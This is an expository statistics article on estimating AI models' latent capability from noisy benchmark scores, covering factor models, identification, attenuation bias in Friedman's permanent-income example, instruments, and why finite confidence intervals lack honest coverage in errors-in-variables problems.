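# Estimating an AI model's latent capability from noisy benchmark scores, with valid confidence sets

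## Latent capability, measurement error and coverage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. AI developers, buyers and regulators use benchmark scores as evidence of what an AI model can do, but nobody directly observes the capability behind a score, such as skill at mathematics or at finding security holes in software. Statisticians call such a quantity latent. Psychologists and economists have worked with latent quantities for over a century, because they can measure intelligence, human capital or long-run income only through imperfect tests and records. Their work produced two related families of methods. Errors-in-variables models correct a regression for measurement error in an explanatory variable, and latent-variable models use several imperfect indicators to learn about the hidden quantity they share.

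If a model scores 70% on one benchmark and 55% on another, the average of 62.5% doesn't establish how capable the model is or how certain we can be about it. The 55% benchmark may be harder, or questions from the other one may have leaked into the model's training data. For this reason, Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, separate scoring from measuring. A physicist can measure temperature by the height of a mercury column because she knows how mercury expands with heat, but for most benchmarks no one has worked out the corresponding relation between score and capability. This also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act ties its "systemic risk" category to a model's capabilities and names benchmarks among the tools for evaluating them (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

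### The measurement equation

The simplest way to write down a relation between score and capability is a straight line with error:

x_j = μ_j + λ_j θ + e_j

Here x_j is a model's score on benchmark j, and θ is its latent capability, which is the same for every benchmark. The intercept μ_j is the average score of models whose θ is zero, so an easy benchmark has a high μ_j. The factor loading λ_j is how much the score rises when θ rises by one unit. The error e_j covers everything else that affects the score, including lucky guesses, mislabelled answers, leaked questions, and any skill that only benchmark j requires.

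With this equation the 70% and the 55% need not conflict. If the intercepts are 60 and 45 points and both loadings are 10 points, both scores point to θ = 1. If the harder benchmark has a loading of only 5 points, its score points to θ = 2, and the errors have to account for the disagreement. So the answer to "how capable?" depends on intercepts and loadings that somebody must first estimate, and estimating them takes scores from many models. (A straight line can also run past 100%, which is one reason why item response theory, a family of models for single questions, uses an S-shaped curve.)

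The equation is a fairly strong assumption. Truong and Koyejo describe a rival, the network model, in which no latent variable exists and test items correlate because they affect each other directly. They add that it is often impossible to distinguish the two models using data. Even someone who accepts latent variables may want more than one. Kearns, for example, replaces θ in the equation with a vector of capabilities.

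The evidence for a single dominant θ is good, but what it represents is less clear. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The average correlation between pairs of its twelve benchmarks was 0.79, every pair correlated positively, and only one factor met a standard statistical rule for retention. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in that factor. On an older leaderboard of open models, Kearns found that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for model size. These relationships don't make the factor spurious, because newer and larger models are more capable. But the correlations alone don't justify labelling it "reasoning ability".

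### Three targets

To say how uncertain an estimate is, we first have to define what it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that the test's makers might have included.

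If a model always gives the same answers and gets 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the wider class of questions, is uncertain because a different 200 questions could have given a different score. The usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), gives a margin of about 6 points either way. Evaluators often report this margin without saying which accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, shows that the interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models' benchmark accuracies can therefore differ significantly even when the evidence that their generalized accuracies differ is weak.

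Latent capability is supposed to account for performance on benchmarks with quite different questions, and it is not a percentage. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, distinguish accuracy, which classical test theory models as a true score plus random error, from ability, which drives the chance of success on each question. Papers sometimes differ in what they mean by ability. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for the latent ability of language models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and words its conclusions as claims about ability "in this dataset". That ability is narrower than one shared by a dozen benchmarks, and a confidence interval for it may be far too short for the broader ability.

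### Kinds of error

The harm a measurement error does depends on what the error is correlated with. Classical error has mean zero and is unrelated to the true value, as when a model guesses luckily on some questions and unluckily on others. Its best-known effect is attenuation, which shrinks an estimated slope toward zero when the explanatory variable is mismeasured. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) explains that classical error in the outcome variable only makes estimates less precise.

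In Berkson error, the true value varies around the recorded value, the reverse of classical error. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (Schennach, 2013) uses the standard example of a researcher who knows the average air pollution in a region and assigns it to everyone who lives there, although each person's real exposure varies around that average. An AI analyst would introduce the same kind of error by giving every fine-tuned variant of a model the score of its base model. The recorded variable has a higher variance than the true one under classical error and a lower variance under Berkson error, as *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) describes.

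Non-classical errors depend on the true value or on other variables in the analysis. Berkson error formally belongs to this category but has its own name because it is much better behaved. *Measurement systems* (Schennach, 2021) gives self-reported income as the familiar example, since people with low incomes tend to overstate them and people with high incomes tend to understate them. Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is also non-classical. It only raises scores, and it probably affects some developers and release dates more than others.

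The phrasing of questions can do similar harm, though less obviously. Jo and Wilson compared seven open models' scores on original and reworded benchmark questions across eight tasks. Scores differed systematically in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, by as much as 15 percentage points in either direction. Because one team writes all of a benchmark's questions in one style, the effect of that style does not average out as the benchmark grows.

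For classical error there is a convenient summary of how good an indicator is. The reliability ratio is the share of an indicator's variance that comes from the latent variable:

reliability of x_j = λ_j² Var(θ) / Var(x_j)

The ratio is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0 for pure noise. Computing it requires λ_j and Var(θ), which are both unobserved.

### What three benchmarks can determine

Such a quantity is identified, in the basic sense of the term, if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Lewbel (2016) counted more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics.

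Some of the difficulty is only a matter of convention. Multiplying every model's θ by ten and dividing every loading by ten leaves all the scores unchanged. So does adding a constant to every θ, if the intercepts are adjusted to absorb it. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit for θ, which is called normalisation. A common normalisation gives θ a mean of zero across models and sets λ₁ = 1, so that one unit of θ corresponds to one unit of score on benchmark 1. Readers need to know the normalisation to interpret a statement such as "this model's capability is 2.3".

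The rest has to come from the way scores move together across models. The natural measure is the covariance, the average product of two scores' deviations from their means. If the errors on different benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to θ, they drop out of the covariances, and only the shared part remains:

c₁₂ = λ₁λ₂ Var(θ), c₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ Var(θ), c₂₃ = λ₂λ₃ Var(θ)

Heckman (2021), in *Factor Models*, solves these by taking ratios. Let scores be in units of ten percentage points, and suppose the covariances across a large number of models are c₁₂ = 0.8, c₁₃ = 0.5 and c₂₃ = 0.4. With λ₁ = 1:

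- λ₂ = c₂₃ / c₁₃ = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8
- λ₃ = c₂₃ / c₁₂ = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5
- Var(θ) = c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1

If the scores have variances of 2, 1 and 0.5, their reliability ratios are 0.50, 0.64 and 0.50. We now know the variance of θ and how it relates to each benchmark, even though we have not observed θ for any model.

Two benchmarks are not enough to identify both λ₂ and Var(θ), because they supply only one covariance, c₁₂ = λ₂ Var(θ) = 0.8. A loading of 0.8 with a variance of 1 fits it exactly, and so does a loading of 0.4 with a variance of 2. Because θ cannot contribute more variance to a score than the score has, Var(θ) must lie between 0.64 and 2, but even unlimited data would not narrow that range further. Econometricians call this partial identification. Assuming that both benchmarks have the same loading, as two forms of one exam might, would identify Var(θ), but there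 is little reason to believe that of two unrelated benchmarks. Measuring more than one capability requires more benchmarks. Schennach gives the standard condition, due to Anderson and Rubin, under which k latent factors need at least 2k + 1 indicators.

All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated, which Williams (2018), in *Identification of the Linear Factor Model*, calls hard to justify in many economic applications. It looks even harder to justify for benchmarks, because two of them may draw on the same exam papers and leak into training data together, use the same answer format, or rely on the same automated judge. If the errors on benchmarks 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.2 for one of these reasons and nothing else changes, c₁₂ rises to 1.0, and an analyst who follows the same steps gets different answers.

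| | Errors unrelated (the truth) | Estimate with a shared error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| c₁₂ | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| λ₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| λ₃ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Var(θ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Reliability of benchmark 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Reliability of benchmark 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of benchmark 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the three covariances, because with three equations and three unknowns the wrong solution fits as perfectly as the right one. Testing more models would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong solution. The mistake also makes the two benchmarks with a common flaw look more reliable and the sound one look less reliable, so an index that weights benchmarks by their apparent quality will give the flawed pair even more weight.

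A fourth benchmark helps, but only partly. Williams notes that with four indicators the model remains identified even if one pair of errors is correlated. If the new benchmark has a loading of 0.6 and an unrelated error, then c₁₄ = 0.6, c₂₄ = 0.48 and c₃₄ = 0.3. With a single θ and unrelated errors, c₁₂c₃₄ would equal c₁₃c₂₄. The products are 0.30 and 0.24, so the analyst can see that this model is wrong. But the same six covariances fit two explanations equally well. In one, benchmarks 1 and 2 share an error of 0.2 and Var(θ) is 1. In the other, benchmarks 3 and 4 share an error of 0.06 and Var(θ) is 1.25. To choose between them, the analyst needs information from outside the scores about how people built and ran the benchmarks.

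Psychologists estimate covariances across people sampled from a population. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the same sense, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and because the set of models changes so fast that stable factors are hard to find. A loading estimated on last year's models may not hold for this year's models.

### One model's capability stays uncertain

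Even if the analyst knows every loading and error variance exactly, a particular model's capability is still uncertain, because the only evidence about it is its own three scores. Schennach notes that, in general, one cannot hope to assign a specific value of the latent variable to each unit in the sample, though one can learn about its distribution.

Each benchmark contributes information λ_j² / Var(e_j) about θ, and the best unbiased combination of the scores has variance equal to one over the total information. In the example without a shared error, the error variances are 1, 0.36 and 0.25, the total information is 1 + 1.78 + 1 = 3.78, and the standard error is √(1/3.78) ≈ 0.51. With normally distributed errors, a 95% interval for one model's θ therefore extends about 1.0 in each direction, or ten percentage points on the scale of benchmark 1. The standard deviation of θ across all models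 is also 1.0, so an interval centred on the average model contains roughly two-thirds of all models.

Testing more models does not shorten the interval. *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2023), a review, states formally that with a fixed number of indicators, the loadings converge on their true values as the sample grows, but the factors do not. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) adds that the number of measurements has to grow without limit to estimate individual scores consistently. Halving the interval in the example takes twelve benchmarks of the same quality, all with unrelated errors.

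One option is to count every question as an indicator. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) derives valid confidence intervals for latent factors from a large table of models against questions, even when many cells are empty. The theory assumes that answers are independent once the latent factors are given, and that every cell has the same probability of being filled, at random. An evaluator can meet the second assumption by drawing questions at random, but a public leaderboard does not meet it. In Zhu's snapshot, only 96 of 421 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the missing scores were concentrated in the newer, job-like tests. Independence is harder to achieve. Kearns argues from the law of large numbers that many flawed benchmarks can together give a good estimate of a capability, which is right to the extent that their flaws are separate.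 Ten thousand questions from three benchmarks share three sets of authors and three formats, so they may give little more information about the broad θ than three indicators would.

### Coverage

The coverage of a confidence set is the probability, over repeated samples, that the set contains the true value. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with new measurement errors, about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals should contain the model's θ. Any particular interval either contains θ or does not, so the 95% in "plus or minus 1.0 at 95%" describes the procedure that produced the interval.

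Coverage can depend on the true value, and many intervals cover less often than they should at some values. On a test of 100 questions, the usual formula for a 95% interval around a percentage covers a true accuracy of 70% close to 95% of the time. But a model whose true accuracy is 99% has a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. The formula then gives a margin of zero around 100%, so the interval misses the true accuracy, and coverage is about 63%. A larger test would fix the problem at 99%, but for any test size the formula still fails at some accuracy closer to 100%.

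Honest coverage excludes this. A 95% confidence set C has honest coverage if the probability that it contains θ is at least 95% for every parameter value that the model allows, including the least favourable:

inf P(θ ∈ C) ≥ 0.95

where the infimum, the lowest value, runs over all permitted values of θ and also of the loadings, intercepts and error variances. An interval from minus infinity to infinity passes this test, of course, so the aim is a set that is honest and still short enough to use. The guarantee is also relative to the model. If the permitted values leave out shared errors between benchmarks, a set can be honest in the technical sense and miss the truth most of the time.

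Coverage is hard to check for a latent quantity because its true value is never observed. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores and finds that nearly all of them contain the score the model later received. This tests coverage for the observed score x_j, but not for the latent capability θ. To check coverage for θ, an analyst has to rely on mathematical proof or on simulations in which the true θ is chosen in advance, and both assume that the measurement equation is correct.

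Bayesian credible intervals look similar to confidence intervals but have a different coverage guarantee. The analyst starts from a prior distribution for θ, updates it with the scores, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. If the prior matches the real spread of capabilities, these intervals contain the true θ 95% of the time on average over all models, though coverage for a given model can be higher or lower. In the three-benchmark example, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the credible interval is a little shorter than the confidence interval (±0.9 instead of ±1.0), and the prior pulls its centre about a fifth of the way toward the average model. Coverage is 97% for a model of average capability but only about 75% for one three standard deviations above average, where nearly all the misses are intervals that lie too low. An evaluator checking whether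 a new model has crossed a danger threshold is usually looking at a model far above average.

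## Permanent income: estimating a relation when one variable is measured with error

Researchers often want to know how capability relates to another outcome, such as how much time a model saves programmers. Regressing the outcome on a benchmark score instead of θ biases the slope, and adding more models does not remove the bias. Economists know this problem well from household surveys, which record one year's income even though families plan their spending over a longer period.

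Surveys had long shown families with high incomes consuming a smaller share of them. Friedman (1957), in *The Permanent Income Hypothesis*, a chapter of his book on consumption, argued that this pattern could come from the way surveys measure income. He split measured income into a permanent component, which reflects a family's wealth, training and occupation, and a transitory one, which covers the year's good or bad luck along with any survey error. His hypothesis was that planned consumption is a fixed fraction of permanent income, for rich and poor alike. With every variable expressed as a deviation from its mean, the model is:

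y = p + u

c = βp + v

Here y is measured income, p is permanent income and u is transitory income. Measured consumption c depends on p with slope β, and v is consumption noise. Friedman assumed that p, u and v are uncorrelated with each other. He thought that transitory income was unrelated to permanent income almost by definition. The assumption that transitory income is unrelated to unplanned spending is much stronger. He defended it partly by counting durable goods as savings, so a family that spends a windfall on a car has mostly saved it.

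### Attenuation

The slope from an ordinary regression of c on y is their covariance divided by the variance of y. Since u and v are unrelated to everything else, only p contributes to the covariance:

slope = Cov(c, y) / Var(y) = β × Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(u))

The last fraction is the reliability ratio of measured income, so the regression estimates the true slope β times that ratio. Suppose β is 0.9, permanent income has variance 0.7, transitory income has variance 0.3 and consumption noise has variance 0.1. The reliability ratio is then 0.7, and the regression estimates 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A larger sample narrows the ordinary confidence interval around 0.63 rather than around the true slope of 0.9.

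Families whose measured income is one unit above the mean have had 0.3 units of good luck on average. Their permanent income is therefore only 0.7 units above the mean, and their consumption is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 units above its mean. Families with low measured incomes have had bad luck on average, so they appear to overspend. As a result, the fitted line crosses the true line at the mean and is flatter, which is the pattern in the surveys.

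Attenuation also makes groups look different when they behave alike. If farmers had the same β of 0.9 but, because harvests vary, a reliability ratio of 0.45, their estimated slope would be about 0.41. An analyst could easily mistake the gap between 0.63 and 0.41 for a difference in thrift. The econometrician Jerry Hausman calls the general tendency of estimates to come out smaller than expected the "Iron Law of Econometrics" (quoted in Blankmeyer 2020, *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points*).

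### Bounds from two regressions

The analyst can also run the regression the other way, with income as the outcome. In the example, the variance of c is 0.9² × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.667, so the slope of income on consumption is 0.63 / 0.667. The reciprocal, 0.667 / 0.63, or about 1.06, estimates consumption per unit of income. This time, noise in consumption biases the estimate upward.

The truth lies between the two estimates because variances cannot be negative. The data supply three numbers: Var(y) = 1, Cov(c, y) = 0.63 and Var(c) = 0.667. For any candidate slope β, the model then requires:

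- Var(p) = 0.63 / β
- Var(u) = 1 − 0.63 / β
- Var(v) = 0.667 − 0.63 β

Every slope β between 0.63 and 1.06 fits the three numbers perfectly. A β below 0.63 would make the transitory variance negative, and a β above 1.06 would make the noise variance negative.

| Slope β | Permanent variance | Transitory variance | Consumption noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
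| 0.90 (the truth) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

This is partial identification again, and it requires no outside information about the size of either error. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the bounds to Ragnar Frisch in 1934, while Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, traces them to Gini in 1921. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the upper bound is much less well known than the lower one.

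Friedman computed both regressions for a 1947–48 survey in *A Miscellany* (1957). He estimated elasticities, the percentage change in consumption associated with a 1% change in income. If families consume a fixed fraction of permanent income, the true elasticity is 1. The forward regression gave 0.82 and the reverse regression 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so the bounds contain 1. Data from 1941 fitted less well. The reverse regression gave exactly 1.00, which would imply no transitory consumption, and Friedman could not tell whether his hypothesis or the tables' adjustment for family size was at fault.

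The bounds are often too wide to use. The upper bound equals the lower bound divided by the squared correlation between c and y, and Erickson notes that a correlation of 0.1 can give an interval from 0.1 to 10. The bounds also require u and v to be uncorrelated. Erickson's counterexample is a severe illness, which lowers a family's income and changes its spending in the same year. Survey methods can also make u and v correlated. Friedman warned that when researchers calculate consumption as income minus savings, any error in income also enters consumption. The 1947–48 figures came from records of income and savings, so this objection probably applies to them.

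If the correlation between u and v could be anything, no bounds exist, but Erickson shows that limiting the correlation restores them. In the running example, his formula gives bounds of 0.59 and 1.12 if the correlation is at most 0.5, only slightly wider than before. The bounds disappear when the permitted correlation reaches 0.77, the correlation between measured income and measured consumption. A negative correlation doesn't widen the bounds.

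### Several mismeasured variables

With more than one mismeasured explanatory variable, the bounds may fail even if all the errors are unrelated. Leamer and Klepper (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, extended the two-regression idea. With k explanatory variables, the analyst runs k + 1 regressions, using each variable in turn as the outcome, and solves each regression for the original slopes. If every regression gives the same pattern of signs, the true slopes lie within the convex hull of the k + 1 results, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the signs differ, the set of possible slopes is unbounded.

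Suppose an analyst explains consumption by income and wealth, all three have variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary regression gives slopes of 0.44 and 0.44. Regressing income on the other two variables and solving for consumption gives slopes of 2.25 and −1, and doing the same with wealth gives −1 and 2.25. The signs disagree, so the data put no bounds on the true slopes. This happens because measured income and measured wealth could be two noisy readings of a single variable, in which case any two slopes that add up to 1 fit the data, including 100 and −99. *Linear models based on noisy data and the Frisch scheme* (Ning, Georgiou and colleagues, 2013) gives the general theorem, which Koopmans recognised in 1937 and Reiersøl later proved. The theorem uses the signs in the inverse of the covariance matrix to determine whether the data permit more than one linear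 relation among the true variables.

Outside knowledge about the size of the errors can restore the bounds. *Consistent sets of estimates for regressions with correlated or uncorrelated measurement errors* (Bekker, Kapteyn and Wansbeek, 1985) shows that an upper limit on the error variances and covariances confines the slopes to an ellipsoid, if the limit is tight enough to rule out perfect collinearity among the true variables. In an application to the income that households said they needed, the paper caps the standard deviation of the errors at 15 to 40% of each variable's standard deviation. This assumes reliability ratios of at least 0.84, considerably higher than the 0.7 in the running example.

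A second outcome that depends on the same poorly measured variable can also help. *Measurement Error in Multiple Equations* (2018) studies companies' investment, saving and debt, all of which may depend on a poorly measured ratio, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Analysing the equations together gives narrower bounds than analysing each separately.

### Assuming the size of the error

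To get a single estimate of the slope, the analyst has to add an assumption or more data. If the transitory variance is known to be 0.3, the reliability ratio is 0.7 and the corrected slope is 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9. The corrected slope is sensitive to that variance. It would be 0.79 if the variance were 0.2 and 1.05 if it were 0.4. Nghiem, Byrd and Potgieter (2018) observe in *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* that most published corrections assume the error's variance is known. One of these is simulation-extrapolation, in which the analyst adds extra noise to see how the estimate changes and then extrapolates back to zero noise.

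Some analysts assume a ratio between the two error variances. Orthogonal regression, which minimises the perpendicular distance from the points to the line, is correct when the errors in c and y have equal variances. In the example, the transitory variance is three times the variance of the consumption noise, so orthogonal regression gives the wrong slope, 0.77.

Blankmeyer instead assumes that large errors affect fewer than half of the observations, so a robust estimator can fit the majority and give little weight to the rest. He simulated samples with errors in a quarter of the observations. When the true relation was tight, three robust estimators were almost unbiased, while ordinary regression estimates were badly attenuated. When it was loose, as in much economic data, one of the three did no better than ordinary regression. The method might suit contamination that affects only a few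 AI models, but not an error present in every score.

### A second measurement

Suppose that the survey returns a year later and records y₂ = p + u₂, where u₂ is unrelated to p, u and v. Neither income reading is accurate, but together they recover the slope:

1. The two readings share only permanent income, so Cov(y, y₂) = Var(p) = 0.7.
2. Consumption and the second reading also share only permanent income, so Cov(c, y₂) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
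3. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9.

Economists call y₂ an instrument. An instrument has to be related to the true variable and unrelated to the errors in the other two variables. It can be in different units, because if y₂ equals λp + u₂ for some factor loading λ, the loading appears in both covariances and cancels. Averaging the two readings is less effective, since it halves the error variance to 0.15 and raises the slope only to 0.63 / 0.85 = 0.74.

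If luck lasts longer than a year, u and u₂ are correlated. The covariance in step 1 then includes the shared luck, which the method treats as permanent income.

| Covariance of the two income errors | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 (identical errors) | 0.63 |

If the two readings have identical errors, the second is a copy of the first and does not correct the bias. If the second reading's error u₂ is positively correlated with the consumption error v, the slope is biased upward. For example, a covariance of 0.05 between them gives an estimate of 0.68 / 0.7 = 0.97. We cannot detect either problem from the three variables alone.

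Friedman's income data show clear signs that luck in one year carries over into later years. In *Evidence from Income Data* (1957), another chapter of the same book, he used the correlation between a group's incomes in two years to estimate the reliability ratio. For nonfarm families it was about 0.83 to 0.85 in consecutive years, but among Wisconsin taxpayers it fell to 0.69 for incomes six years apart. Under his hypothesis, this ratio should equal the income elasticity of consumption estimated from a single year's survey, and the typical nonfarm elasticity was 0.83. He called the agreement strong evidence for the hypothesis because most of the income data were unrelated to the consumption data.

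The test is somewhat weaker than it looks. Dividing the elasticity of 0.83 by the reliability ratio gives about 1.0 with consecutive years and 1.2 with the six-year gap. Friedman answered that each gap implies a different definition of permanent income. He settled on a horizon of about three years because it matched the consumption data best, so that match cannot count as independent support. Still, the correlations ranged only from about 0.70 to 0.85, so a badly wrong hypothesis would probably have failed at any horizon.

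### Using the shape of the distribution

The bounds use only variances and covariances. If every variable is normally distributed, the data contain no further information about the slope, because means and covariances completely describe a joint normal distribution. In *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, Reiersol (1950) worked out when the distribution's shape can identify the slope. With one explanatory variable and independent errors, the data identify the slope if the true variable is not normal or if neither error is normal, as summarised in *Identification and Estimation of Errors-in-Variables Using Nonnormality of the Unobserved Regressors* (Ben-Moshe, 2014).

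Skewness shows how this works. Incomes have a long upper tail, so the average of p³ is positive, say 0.5. If the errors are independent of p and of each other, then:

- the average of c²y is β² × 0.5 = 0.405
- the average of cy² is β × 0.5 = 0.45

Their ratio is 0.9, and the analyst found it without a second measurement or an error variance. If the distribution is symmetric, both averages are zero and the ratio is meaningless. Estimates of this kind are also unstable, because a few extreme observations dominate an average of third powers. *Higher Moment Estimators for Linear Regression Models With Errors in the Variables* describes most earlier estimators of this kind as "quite erratic".

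Ben-Moshe simulated samples of 1,000 observations with two mismeasured variables and true slopes of 1. When the true variables were skewed, the skewness estimator averaged 1.01 with a standard error of 0.11, while ordinary regression averaged 0.78. When they were symmetric, the skewness estimator averaged 0.83 with a standard error of 1.47. Ben-Moshe's own estimator, which uses the whole shape of the distribution, averaged 1.01 with a standard error of 0.12 in the symmetric case. Another estimator, from Nghiem and colleagues, requires a skewed true variable and symmetric errors but doesn't require the error variance to be known.

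A curved relation can also supply the missing information. *Nonparametric identification and semiparametric estimation of classical measurement error models* (Schennach and Hu, 2012) proves that two observed variables are enough to identify the relation except in special cases, such as a straight line with normal variables. However, all these results require independence, which is stronger than zero correlation. Ben-Moshe proves that his slopes are not identified if the true variables and the errors can depend on each other.

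### Many mismeasured controls

Sometimes the mismeasured variables are only controls. To estimate the effect of a training course on wages, a researcher has to compare people with similar past earnings, health and schooling. If these are measured with error, adjusting for them removes only part of the pre-existing differences between people who took the course and people who did not, and the rest biases the estimate.

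*Inference on Treatment Effects with Repeatedly Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (Kim and Song, 2026) addresses hundreds of controls measured with error. It starts from double machine learning, which uses flexible prediction methods to remove the controls' influence from both the treatment and the outcome, and then relates what is left. With one noisy control, the equation that determines the effect is off by the product of the control's influence on the outcome, the error variance, and the control's influence on the treatment. Neither better prediction methods nor more data shrinks that product.

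Kim and Song's correction requires at least two measurements of each control. Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the true value, so they can estimate the variances and covariances of the errors from the differences. They then subtract the estimated bias. They also show that this is equivalent, up to scale, to using one measurement as an instrument for another. The standard error has to allow for the uncertainty in the estimated error covariances. In a simulation with 1,000 people, 200 controls, two measurements and reliability ratios of 0.8, their 95% intervals covered the true effect 94.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% when they treated the covariances as known. When they added artificial error to real data from an online labour market, the method removed 62 to 89% of the distortion.

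The method allows errors to be correlated within one measurement, as when someone misreports several related items on the same form, but not across measurements. If a person exaggerates by the same amount in both measurements, subtracting one from the other cancels the exaggeration along with the true value, so the method can't detect it. Both measurements must also be on the same scale, which two benchmarks usually are not.

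### Capability in place of income

In the programming example, each AI model corresponds to a household, its latent capability θ to permanent income, its score on one coding benchmark to measured income, and the time it saves programmers to consumption. If the error in the score is classical, regressing time saved on the score would understate the effect of capability.

Using a second run of the same benchmark as the second measurement is like asking for the same year's income twice. The runs share their questions, answer format and any leaked answers, so the method counts their effects as capability. Using a benchmark from a different team is more like asking for income six years later. Suppose time saved has a correlation of 0.6 with every score, and all the variables have variance 1. If two runs of one benchmark correlate at 0.97, using the second run as the instrument gives a slope of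 0.62. Using a different benchmark, with the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found between pairs of benchmarks, gives 0.76. Like Friedman's horizon, the choice of instrument partly defines the latent variable. The slope of 0.76 is the right one if the question is about broad capability and the two benchmarks have no common flaw.

Entering both benchmarks in the regression as separate explanatory variables would usually be a mistake. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, an outcome equally correlated with both must correlate above 0.89 with each for the bounds to be finite. Otherwise, both scores could measure the same θ, like income and wealth in the earlier example.

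Errors shared with the outcome are harder to rule out. Developers may tune their newest models to the format of popular benchmarks and to the tools that programmers use, which would raise the score and the time saved without any change in θ. A benchmark affected by the same tuning is not a valid instrument. Erickson's approach is more realistic because it requires only a limit on the correlation between the errors.

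The shape of the distribution is less useful here than it is for incomes. Skewness methods assume that the measurement error is independent of θ, but the sampling error of a percentage score is largest near 50% and shrinks toward 0 and 100%, so it depends on θ even on a test with no other flaw. A second benchmark can still serve as an instrument, since the error can still average zero at every level of θ. The number of models is also a limit, since Zhu's snapshot had complete scores for only 96 configurations, compared with the 1,000 observations in Ben-Moshe's simulations.

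## Why ordinary confidence intervals fail here, and which confidence sets hold

The last section corrected slopes by dividing one estimate by another, such as 0.63 by 0.7. If the denominator could be close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything, but the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, always has a finite length. In errors-in-variables models, every interval that is always finite, including this one, has an honest (worst-case) coverage of zero.

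Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in most linear and nonlinear errors-in-variables regressions, no confidence set for key parameters such as the slope has both positive honest coverage and a finite expected diameter, so lowering the confidence level to 50% or even 1% doesn't help. The diameter of a confidence set is the largest distance between two of its points, which for an interval is its length. The theorem also covers inverse regression, in which an analyst uses a fitted line to work back from a reading to the quantity that produced it. Estimating a model's capability from its benchmark score is an inverse regression problem.

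An honest coverage of zero means that the interval almost never contains the true value for some parameter values, though it may work well for others.

### Why no finite interval can work

Suppose a household's measured income is its permanent income p plus transitory income, which has a known variance of 0.3, and its consumption is βp plus noise. The slope β is identified as long as p varies at all between households. But the less p varies, the less β affects the data. If p hardly varies, a sample from a population with a slope of 1 looks just like a sample from one with a slope of 1,000. In the limit where p doesn't vary, measured income is all transitory, consumption is all noise, and β has no effect on either.

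The proof builds on this limit:

1. A 95% set with honest coverage must contain the slope 1 in at least 95% of samples from any population with that slope, however little p varies. The same goes for slopes of 1,000 and 1,000,000.
2. As the variance of p shrinks, all these populations approach the same pure-noise population. In samples of pure noise, the set must therefore contain each of these slopes at least 95% of the time.
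3. Since this holds for slopes of any size, the set must be unbounded in at least 95% of pure-noise samples.
4. With normal errors, any kind of sample that can come from pure noise can also come from every other population. The set therefore has some chance of being unbounded everywhere, which makes its expected diameter infinite.

In a large survey with a reliability ratio of 0.83, the chance in step 4 is negligible and the usual interval is fine. But to rely on that interval, the analyst has to know that the population is favourable.

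More data reduces the problem but does not remove it. For any given population, the coverage of a good interval approaches 95% as the sample grows. But Hwang and Liu (1992) emphasise in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* that at any fixed sample size, some populations vary so little in p that coverage is close to zero. They also show that collecting data in a fixed number of stages doesn't help, while fully sequential sampling, in which the analyst decides after each observation whether to continue and sets no limit in advance, does. That is hard to do when the observations are AI models, because developers release a limited number of them.

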